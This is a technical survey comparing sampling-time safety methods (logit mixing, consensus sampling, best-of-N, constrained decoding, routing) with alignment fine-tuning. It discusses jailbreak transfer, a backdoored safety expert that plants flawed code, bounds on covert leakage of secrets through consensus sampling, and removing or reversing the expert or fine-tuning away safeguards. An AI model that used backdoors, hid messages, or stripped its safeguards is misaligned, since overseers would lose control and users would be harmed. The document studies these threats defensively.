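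Alignment training held up much better. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the aligned version of the base model in the first row, gave harmless replies to 62.2% of WildJailbreak prompts without any expert, about twice the combination's 30.1%. On AdvBench the two were nearly equal, at 99.8% and 98.3%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would conclude that mixing had replaced the training. Adding the expert to the aligned model lowered its WildJailbreak score to 52.0%, and adding it to a version further trained on wealth-management dialogues lowered that model's score by 18.5 points.

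The older SafeDecoding results look better. Xu and colleagues tried six kinds of jailbreak in 2024, with success rates of 0% to 9% on Vicuna and 0% to 4% on Llama 2 7B Chat. But both were chat models, and the attacks predate the defence. Xu and colleagues expected attackers to respond with new methods, and suggested choosing the mixing weight and the number of steered tokens at random so that attackers could not plan around fixed settings. Chawla and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to ALIGNBEAM either, and they describe the WildJailbreak result as a rough lower bound on its vulnerability.

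Multiplying probabilities does not help here because a product blocks a harmful reply only if at least one model gives that reply a low probability. Suppose a disguised request leads the base model to give "Sure" a probability of 0.90, "Sorry" 0.02 and "Well" 0.08, while the expert gives them 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The plain product gives "Sure" a probability of 0.98, higher than either model alone. With weights of one half each, the probability is 0.84. In the log-ratio form, the expert has no influence if the prompt makes its probabilities match the anti-expert's.

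How often one prompt misleads two models depends partly on how alike they are. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, gave 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They called two models similar if both placed the same harmless prompts close together in their internal representations. They then checked how well a prompt's strength against one model predicted its success against the other. Across all 380 pairings, no highly similar pair showed low transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed high transfer too. (Their measure ranks prompts, so a high value doesn't mean that most prompts succeed on both models.)

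This makes it harder to choose an expert. Products and consensus sampling require models whose harmless replies overlap, and models that similar may also share jailbreaks. The conflict may be milder than this suggests, because Angell and colleagues measured how similar the models' representations were rather than how much their replies overlapped.

Cai and colleagues use a small model to detect jailbreaks aimed at a large one. They tested jailbreaks written for three large models on six small ones of 125 million to one billion parameters. The jailbreaks worked on the small models at widely varying rates, but harmless prompts almost never produced unsafe text. Their filter therefore has a small model draft 20 replies before the large model answers, and blocks the request if a classifier marks more than 15% of the drafts as unsafe. The small model is useful here because it fails on the same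 prompts as the large one, which would make it useless as a safety expert. Compared with running the same classifier on the prompt alone, the filter reduced missed jailbreaks by 57% for one kind of attack and by about 8% for another. Accuracy on harmless requests stayed at 98%.

### A backdoor in one member

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Suppose a company combines a base model with a safety expert that has a backdoor, and a user makes an ordinary programming request that contains the trigger. The base model would write code with the planted flaw 0.1% of the time and sound code otherwise, while the expert would write the flawed code 99% of the time. For simplicity, assume the flawed code and the sound code each have only one version, the anti-expert behaves like the base model, and each method works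 on whole replies.

| Method | Flawed code | Sound code | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum mixture, equal weights | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Plain product | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| Log-ratio form, weight 1 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, five tries | 0.5% | 4.9% | 94.6% |

The log-ratio form does worst because it divides out the low probability that the base model gives harmful tokens, so the expert alone determines the output. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge the same danger for ALIGNBEAM, where a misaligned expert could steer the main model towards harmful output.

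Consensus sampling keeps the flawed code rare, but Kalai and colleagues note that an attacker can force the system to abstain when it relies on only one safe model. A majority of safe models with enough overlap prevents this. With three models, two of them safe, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in a second model to defeat the guarantee. That is difficult if separate organisations trained the models on separate data, but may be easier if one model was trained on another's output or if all of them were trained on the same poisoned web pages.

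Jailbreaks require no such access. Kalai and colleagues point out that some jailbreaks work on many models, regardless of who trained them, so a single prompt can make every member unsafe. They conclude that the members would need better safety training before the method could help against jailbreaks, which seriously limits it as a replacement for alignment training.

### Hidden messages

An attacker might also use a corrupted model to secretly leak information, for example by encoding a stolen password in its choice of words. Kalai and colleagues prove that a single response from consensus sampling can carry at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of hidden information, where $R$ is the maximum number of tries.

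The proof replaces the algorithm with an equivalent procedure in which the safe models write $R$ candidate replies and the corrupted models affect only which candidate, if any, the user receives. That leaves $R + 1$ possible outcomes, and choosing among them conveys at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits. The limit is 1 bit with one candidate, 2.3 bits with four and 4 bits with 15. A similar bound holds when the prompt varies, but it counts only what leaks beyond the information already in the safe models' replies.

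In the image experiment described earlier, the hidden card number took up 67 bits. With four tries, the chance that a returned image contains the whole number is at most four times the chance that a safe model produces it by accident. If accidental numbers are random, that limit is less than one in $10^{19}$.

However, leakage adds up over repeated calls. At 2.3 bits each, 29 responses could in principle carry the card number. A service that answers 10,000 requests a day could leak up to about 23,000 bits a day, or three kilobytes, which is enough for many passwords. Kalai and colleagues expect real leakage to be much lower, since an attacker who doesn't know the other models can't leak the full amount the limit allows. The limit also ignores how important each bit is, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question.

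For models that overlap too little, Kalai and colleagues describe a looser version that multiplies the chance of accepting a reply by $2^L$, capped at 1, and can leak about $L$ more bits. With $L = 10$ and four tries, the limit is 12 bits per response, so six responses could carry the card number. The bound on unsafe replies also grows by a factor of 1,024. That bound is still useful against a 67-bit secret, but it gives no guarantee if the safe models write harmful replies 0.1% of the time.

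### Whoever runs the sampler can leave out the expert

All these protections depend on the program running as designed. Someone who has the weights can run the base model alone, which takes no training or special skill. In ALIGNBEAM, setting the mixing weight to zero does this by removing the expert's probabilities from the average. Xu and colleagues require SafeDecoding's weight to be zero or more, but whoever runs the program chooses whether to follow that rule. The log-ratio formula also permits negative weights. Researchers have shown on open models that a person who controls the sampler can reverse the expert's effect.

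External filters have the same weakness. Cai and colleagues write that filters on a model's inputs and outputs can reduce jailbreaks even by attackers with full access. This can be true only if the attacker cannot switch the filters off, but people who run a model on their own hardware can remove them.

For many open models, an attacker gains little by removing the expert, because developers already publish the base model alongside the aligned one, as with Llama 3.1. The attacker gains more if the developer would otherwise have released only an aligned model.

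### Fine-tuned safety is fragile too

Defenders of mixing can reply that alignment training is also easy to undo. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) started with Llama 2 7B Chat, which fully complied with none of 520 harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples selected for their likely effect on safety, it complied with 71.0%. With 100 harmless examples chosen at random, it complied with 13.0%, though this varied a lot between runs. How much a small set of benign examples weakens a model's safety therefore depends heavily on which examples are used.

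In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that existing harmless datasets also weakened three more recent models, though only modestly. But they showed that training data with no harmful content can still do substantial damage, so screening for harmful content is not enough. Attackers may not need the weights. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recounts earlier work in which fine-tuning removed the safeguards of GPT-4, a closed model.

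If a company lets customers fine-tune the main model but keeps the sampler and the expert on its own servers, mixing has an advantage because the customers' training leaves the expert unchanged. In the wealth-management example, further training had reduced the share of harmless replies on Sorry-Bench from 83.6% to 75.7%, and ALIGNBEAM raised it to 85.0%. On a hosted service without fine-tuning, customers can neither remove the expert nor retrain the model. Resistance to jailbreaks then matters most, and the WildJailbreak results favour alignment training.

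The difference is largest for models that people download. An attacker can remove an expert by changing one setting, while undoing alignment training takes some data and a short training run. Neither safeguard will stop a determined attacker. But fine-tuned safety is part of the published weights, so it works in any software that loads them. An expert protects only users whose software runs it, so some people would end up with an unaligned model without intending to.

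Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of an open model's pre-training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data appear to withstand more adversarial fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. Such safeguards are hard to compare because studies use different attacks and measures, so *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models, including base models, against the same nine kinds of tampering.

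## Fine-tuning and sampling-time mixing compared and combined

Fine-tuning changes which replies a model is likely to write, while methods that leave the weights alone are limited to what the models already produce. The clearest example is best-of-N, which draws N complete replies and returns the one with the highest reward.

### How many draws a good answer takes

Best-of-N can only return a reply that the model has actually written. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call this requirement coverage. They measure it by comparing a target distribution $P^*$ over replies with the base model's distribution $P$:

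$$C = \sum_y P^*(y)\,\frac{P^*(y)}{P(y)}$$

If the target is a single reply to which the base model gives probability $p$, then $C = 1/p$. The same holds if the target is the base model restricted to a set of acceptable replies with total probability $p$. The chance that $N$ independent draws from the base model include an acceptable reply is $1-(1-p)^N$.

| Probability of an acceptable reply | Coverage coefficient | Chance of one in 100 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
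|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1% | 29,956 |

At 300 tokens per reply, the second row means writing about nine million tokens to answer one request.

These figures assume that the reward model always recognises the acceptable reply. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the base model's replies, and $R$ the largest possible reward. Huang and colleagues prove that, once $N$ is somewhat larger than $C$, the true reward of best-of-N falls short of the target's by at most a constant times

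$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

More draws shrink the first term but increase the second, because they also turn up more of the rare replies that the reward model overrates.

Suppose the reward model gives its top score to a harmful reply that the base model writes 0.01% of the time. Best-of-N succeeds only if the draws include an acceptable reply and no copy of the harmful one. If the base model writes acceptable replies 1% of the time, the success rate peaks at about 95%, with 460 draws. If acceptable replies are as rare as the harmful one, the success rate peaks at 25%, with about 6,900 draws, and falls to 5% at 30,000 draws.

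Huang and colleagues also prove that every algorithm relying on the same reward model has a worst-case loss of at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. For an error $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.025 when $C$ is 100 and 0.25 when $C$ is 10,000. The bound also applies to fine-tuning against that reward model, because the proof concerns the information in the reward model, however an algorithm uses it.

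They drew 8,192 replies per problem from the small model Phi-3-Mini. Choosing among these by the scores of a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy on school maths by 5.6%, while using a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised it by 13.1%. Their remedy multiplies a reply's base probability by a factor that is zero below a reward threshold and grows linearly with the reward above it. With the smaller reward model, this turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, which was within the margin of error. The gain with the larger reward model stayed about the same.

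Sampling with the linear factor also takes far fewer draws. The linear factor can multiply a reply's probability by at most about $R/\beta$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the base model. The exponential factor in the KL-penalty formula can reach $e^{R/\beta}$. A program that draws replies and rejects most of them needs roughly as many draws as the largest value the factor can take. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 10 draws for the linear factor and about 22,000 for the exponential one.

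### What mixing can reach and what training adds

Logit mixing can make a refusal likely even when the base model rarely produces one. Suppose the base model opens with "Sorry" 0.01% of the time, the safety expert 90% and the anti-expert 0.1%. With a mixing weight of 1, the log-ratio form multiplies the base probability of "Sorry" by 900 and that of everything else by about 0.1. After rescaling, "Sorry" has a probability of 47%, which rises to 99.99% with a mixing weight of 2. Best-of-N would need 10,000 draws from the base model on average to get one reply that opens with "Sorry".

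The rule of $1/p$ draws hardly limits mixing when the outcome depends on a few tokens that the expert handles well, but it does when success depends on many decisions about which the expert provides no information. If an answer requires 20 correct choices and the base model makes each with probability 0.5, it gets all of them right about once in a million tries. An expert that raises each probability to 0.8 brings this to 1.2%, while one whose log-ratio is zero at those tokens leaves it unchanged.

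Training can add information that neither model has, such as expert demonstrations or people's judgments of the large model's replies. It can also teach a large model to apply knowledge that the small expert lacks, as in the earlier example of a dangerous chemical with an obscure name. Training can also make a long search worthwhile. A developer can sample 10,000 replies to find one good one, train on it, and start the next round with a model that writes such replies more often, whereas best-of-N has to repeat the search for every request.

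In the transfer experiments, mixing achieved between about a quarter and nearly nine-tenths of the gain from fine-tuning the large model. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) provides a stricter comparison. Xie, Wan and colleagues fine-tuned both the small and the large model in each of four pairs on 11 tasks, mostly classification and multiple-choice questions. The table shows average accuracy.

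| Large model (small model) | Large, untuned | Small, fine-tuned | Proxy-tuning | Large, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (7B) | 55.9% | 85.3% | 84.9% | 88.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 (v0.1) | 77.2% | 87.5% | 81.9% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 14B (8B) | 84.9% | 90.8% | 84.0% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B (14B) | 79.3% | 90.8% | 87.5% | 94.1% |

In every pair, proxy-tuning did worse than the small fine-tuned model alone, which also takes less compute to run. With Qwen3 it even did slightly worse than the untuned large model. These tasks put mixing at a disadvantage, because the small fine-tuned models were within about three points of the large ones, so a larger model's knowledge could add little.

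Mixing a fine-tuned model with its starting point can also beat using the fine-tuned model alone. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this with models trained on people's preferences, at a weight of 2. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the win rate rose from 45.5% to 58.0% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 26.2% to 36.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. For two smaller models, the mixtures did worse than the fine-tuned models on AlpacaEval 2. Those two results are doubtful because the published scores of the two mixtures are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error. The comparison also did not include a model retrained with half the KL penalty, which might have gained as much as the mixture.

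### Running costs

As a rule of thumb, a model with $n$ parameters performs $2n$ arithmetic operations for each token it reads or writes, and $6n$ for each token of training. The table compares a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model with a base model of that size steered by a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, assuming two bytes of memory per parameter.

| | Fine-tuned 70B model | 70B base with two 7B models |
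|---|---|---|
| Operations per generated token | 140 billion | 168 billion |
| Memory for the weights | 140 GB | 168 GB |
| Operations per training token | 420 billion | 42 billion |

Mixing saves 378 billion operations per training token but adds 28 billion per generated token. Training the large model therefore takes less total computation once the system has generated more than 13.5 times as many tokens as the training set contains. For a training set of 100 million tokens and replies of 500 tokens, that threshold is 2.7 million replies, which a service would reach in nine months at 10,000 replies a day or in under three days at a million a day.

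Prompts lower the break-even point, because the small models have to read them too. With 1,500 tokens of prompt per reply, it falls to 675,000 replies. Reinforcement learning raises the break-even point because it takes more compute. Zhu and colleagues estimate that repeating DeepSeek-R1's training on a model of only 1.5 billion parameters would take at least 70,000 hours on an A100, a processor common in AI training. If training takes 100 times as much compute as in the example and prompts are short, break-even comes at about 270 million replies, or nine months at a million a day.

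Mixing also looks better for a developer who often changes base models, because the same small pair can be reused, while fine-tuning requires a new training run for each large model. In the example with short prompts, that run is more economical than mixing only if the model writes at least three million replies before the developer replaces it.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to speed, however. Chijiwa and colleagues measured the time per token for emulated fine-tuning, which uses the log-ratio form. Steering Llama 2 13B with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models took 39.8 milliseconds, 53% more than the 26.0 milliseconds for the large model alone, although the pair doubles the total parameter count. Steering Llama 3 8B with a pair of one-billion-parameter models took 43% more time, although the pair adds only 25% to the parameter count.

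When the models run on separate devices, exchanging logits can slow generation. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), two models exchange only their 16 largest logits each, because sending more slowed generation. The program mixes over all the tokens on either list, and if a token is missing from one model's list, it uses the smallest logit on that list. This usually overestimates the missing logit. If "Sorry" is missing from the base model's list, the error makes a refusal more likely, but if "Sure" is missing from the expert's list, the expert does less to lower the probability of a harmful answer.

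### Training a model to imitate the mixture

A developer can pay for mixing once, during training, by teaching a single model to reproduce the mixture's probabilities. Zhu and colleagues' method minimises

$$\text{KL}\big(Q(\cdot \mid h)\;\|\;\text{softmax}(\lambda z_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\lambda) z_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

at each position, where $Q$ is the model in training, $h$ is the text so far, and $z_{\text{aligned}}$ and $z_{\text{ref}}$ are the logits of an aligned model and its reference. Users then run $Q$ alone, at the normal cost.

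The experiment concerned efficient reasoning rather than safety. The reference model was a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, and the aligned model was DeepScaleR, a version of the same model that had learned by reinforcement learning to solve more maths problems with less text. Zhu and colleagues trained the reference model for 200 steps of 16 examples each. AIME is a competition with 30 problems a year, and MATH-500 is a larger and easier set of problems.

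| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30.0% | 19.6% | 80.2% | – |
| DeepScaleR | 37.5% | 30.4% | 85.2% | 34% |
| Imitation, λ = 1.5 | 41.3% | 30.8% | 85.2% | 37% |
| Imitation, λ = 10 | 29.6% | 25.0% | 81.6% | 51% |
| Imitation, λ = 2, repeated once | 29.2% | 25.0% | 81.4% | 55% |
| Imitation, λ = 2, repeated twice | 14.6% | 15.4% | 75.9% | 60% |

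At a weight of 1.5, the imitation matched or beat the aligned model and gave slightly shorter answers. The headline result, a 54.63% reduction in tokens with no loss of accuracy, is relative only to the reference. The model was less accurate than DeepScaleR on all three tests.

Each repeat of the training mixes the reference with the model from the previous round. If each imitation were perfect, one repeat at $\lambda = 2$ would equal a single round at $\lambda = 4$, and two repeats would equal $\lambda = 8$. But two repeats did much worse than a single round at $\lambda = 10$, so errors in the imitation probably accumulate.

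A safety version would use the large base model combined with the small pair as the teacher, much as Fu, Wu and colleagues did for maths. The result would be an ordinary large model, with no separate expert that someone could leave out. But this is alignment training with the mixture providing the training signal, and the trained model would learn the expert's mistakes too.

Zhu and colleagues also describe a version with an adjustable mixing weight. They insert a copy of the model's bottom layer, initialized to have no effect, and train only that copy. During generation, the text passes through the rest of the model twice, once with the extra layer and once without, and the program mixes the two sets of logits. This avoids storing a second model, but the second pass still slows generation.

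### Training a model for its sampler

Ordinary alignment training assumes that users will see a single sample from the model. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, train the model for the sampling procedure $T$ that developers will actually apply. The objective is

$$W^{T}(Q \succ P_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_{\text{ref}})$$

where $W^{T}$ is how often a reply from $Q$ beats one from the reference model after both models have gone through procedure $T$. They prove that the best $Q$ is also the solution of ordinary KL-penalised training with a different reward, so existing training programs can find it.

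The practical method ranks each reply by the share $u$ of the reference model's replies that it beats, transforms that rank, and trains on the result. For best-of-4, the transformed reward is $e^{10u}$, so improving a reply from the 90th percentile to the top raises the reward about 55 times as much as improving it from the 50th to the 60th. The reward favors top replies because best-of-4 discards mediocre ones.

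For safety, the worst reply matters more than the best, because an attacker can send a request many times and keep the most harmful reply. Balashankar and colleagues call this worst-of-N. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, 100 attempts produce at least one harmful reply 63% of the time. The suitable reward is $-e^{-10u}$, which puts nearly all the incentive on improving the worst replies.

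Balashankar and colleagues trained small PaLM 2 models and used a larger one as the judge. Compared with the best existing methods, win rates were up to 3% higher for helpfulness and 8% higher for summaries under best-of-4, and up to 5% higher for harmlessness under worst-of-4. These gains are modest, given that the judge agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time.

The proof covers any sampling procedure, but the practical recipe works only with procedures that depend solely on how replies rank. Logit mixing also depends on the expert's probabilities at each token, so the recipe does not apply to it. Developers have to include the mixture in training to prepare a model for mixing.

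### Training the small model inside the combination

Chijiwa and colleagues' Portable Reward Tuning does this with a single small network. The network outputs a reward $r(v)$ for every token, and training adjusts it to minimise

$$-\log\,\text{softmax}\big(\log P_{\text{base}} + r\big)(v^*)$$

where $v^*$ is the correct next token in the training data. This is the usual loss for fine-tuning, except that the base model stays fixed and the reward network learns what to add. Developers can later replace $P_{\text{base}}$ with another model that has the same vocabulary.

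In tests of maths and instruction-following, the method did about as well as emulated fine-tuning and was faster. Steering Llama 2 13B took only 7% longer per token than running that model alone. The speed advantage was smaller for Llama 3 8B with a one-billion-parameter reward network, where the method added 33% to the time and emulated fine-tuning added 43%.

A reward network can learn only what training improves in the base model it is trained with. Fine-tuning barely improved the one-billion-parameter Falcon 3 model's programming, and the reward network trained with that model made the 7- and 10-billion-parameter versions worse at programming. Chijiwa and colleagues conclude that it acted as noise. The same could happen with a safety reward if the small base model already refuses most of the training requests, because there would be little left to learn.

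Another approach puts the large model itself into the training. Ordinary proxy-tuning trains the expert alone and discovers only afterwards how well it works in the combination. Consistent Proxy Tuning, a method from 2024, minimises the loss of the whole combination,

$$L\big(z^{+} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{large}} - z^{-}),\; v^*\big)$$

and adjusts only the expert's logits $z^{+}$. The large model's weights can remain secret, but its owner has to supply logits for every training example, which is expensive through a commercial interface.

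Xie and colleagues reduce these calls with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values from similar known cases and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They request the large model's logits for about 1% of the training examples, chosen to differ from each other in both content and the small model's response. The Gaussian process then predicts the logits for the other examples. When a prediction is too uncertain, the program calls the large model instead.

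| Large model | Consistent Proxy Tuning | With predicted logits | Share of calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 86.4% | 86.9% | 1.38% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 86.8% | 87.2% | 1.45% |
| Qwen3 14B | 91.8% | 92.1% | 1.58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 92.8% | 92.5% | 1.51% |

Both versions clearly beat plain proxy-tuning, so training the expert for its role evidently helps. The gain was largest with Qwen3, where accuracy rose by about eight points. Both versions also beat the small fine-tuned model in three of the four pairs, but neither ever quite matched the large fine-tuned model.

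It is less clear how much the large model's logits contribute. On one task, accuracy held up when the program called the large model for only two of 8,551 examples. Xie and colleagues suggest that even crude predictions capture broad patterns and that their noise keeps the expert from overfitting. The method is also hard to extend to safety because it fits a separate predictor for each possible answer. This is practical for a question with two or four options, but not for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens at every position of a long reply.

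### Explicit safety limits during sampling

Two other methods set a limit on harm, which none of these objectives does. They use a cost model to score how harmful a reply is and a reward model to score how helpful it is.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, which gives each reply a safety budget and subtracts the safety cost of each new token from it. A reply that uses up its budget receives an infinite penalty. With a budget of 10, for instance, a reply whose parts cost 4, 3 and 5 would fail at the third part. Ji and colleagues prove that if some way of writing replies has a finite expected penalty, the best way stays within the budget with probability 1.

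This guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The cost model can score unfinished replies, and its costs are never negative, so later text cannot restore the budget.
- Some way of answering within the budget exists.
- The program finds the best way of answering. In practice, it samples several continuations, keeps the most promising ones and repeats, with a small trained network to predict how each will end.
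- The cost model recognises harm. A harmful reply with a cost of zero counts as safe.

With a budget of 10, the share of replies that stayed within the limit was 91.04% for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% for the safety-trained Beaver-7B. About 9% of Alpaca's replies exceeded the limit, so the practical search does not achieve what the theorem guarantees. The theorem also does not bound the number of samples, so the coverage problem arises again for a model that rarely writes anything safe. To help the search, the program forbids tokens that appeared at the same position in failed attempts.

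The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so these percentages measure how well the program met that model's criteria rather than how harmful the replies were. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work, and a jailbreak that caused the cost model to score harmful replies as safe would defeat the method.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, limit the average cost instead. Their method, LARA, maximises reward with a KL penalty on the condition that the expected cost is at most $\tau$. The solution replaces the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost and $\lambda$ acts as a price on harm. In this method $\lambda$ is a single number for all prompts, and the best distribution is

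$$P^*(y) \propto P_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)-\lambda c(y))/\beta}$$

A higher price never raises the average cost, so a program can find the right $\lambda$ by repeatedly halving an interval, using sample replies to a small set of calibration prompts. Consider three possible replies to a prompt, with $\beta = 0.2$:

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full harmful answer | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
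| Safe partial answer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives the harmful answer 92% of the time with $\lambda = 0$, 7.4% with $\lambda = 1$, and 5% with $\lambda \approx 1.08$. Most of the remaining probability goes to the partial answer instead of the refusal, because helpfulness still adds to the reward. $\lambda$ is the strength of one factor in a product and is set from a small dataset, as in the weight calibration described in the theory section.

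Chittepu and colleagues assume that the reward and cost models are fixed and bounded, and that at least one way of answering has an average cost strictly below the limit. The limit then holds on average over prompts like those in the calibration set. If the cost model assigns 1 to harmful replies and 0 to safe ones, an average limit of 0.01 permits a system that gives a harmful reply to the same 1% of requests every time, and an attacker will look for those requests.

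The theory also describes complete replies, and Chittepu and colleagues call the method a heuristic when it applies the combined score to each token. Best-of-N is closer to the theory, but it picks the highest-scoring reply rather than sampling from $P^*$, so its average cost can still differ from the target. Of the sampling-time methods they tested, Best-of-N best balanced helpfulness and harmlessness, and its results came close to those of fine-tuning but did not match them.

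### Sending whole requests to another model

A company can also let a different model answer risky requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This is routing rather than mixing, because a router chooses one model to write the whole reply to each request.

Routing avoids several problems of mixing because the models don't need a common vocabulary, neither has to continue text that the other wrote, and only one large model runs for each reply. In mixing, a safety expert steers a capable base model towards refusing, whereas the second model in routing is a weaker one, which limits the damage because it is less capable of giving dangerous help. Anthropic's models have also had alignment training, so the routing supplements that training rather than replacing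 it.

Suppose a router recognises 95% of harmful requests and sends them to a weak model, which gives dangerous help with 1% of them. The other 5% go to a strong model, which gives dangerous help with 10% of them. The combined system then gives dangerous help with $0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 1.45\%$ of harmful requests. If the router misclassifies a harmless request, the user may still get a useful answer from the weaker model, whereas over-refusal would leave them without one. But when a disguised harmful request gets past the router, the strong model writes the entire reply, and only its own training can prevent a harmful answer.
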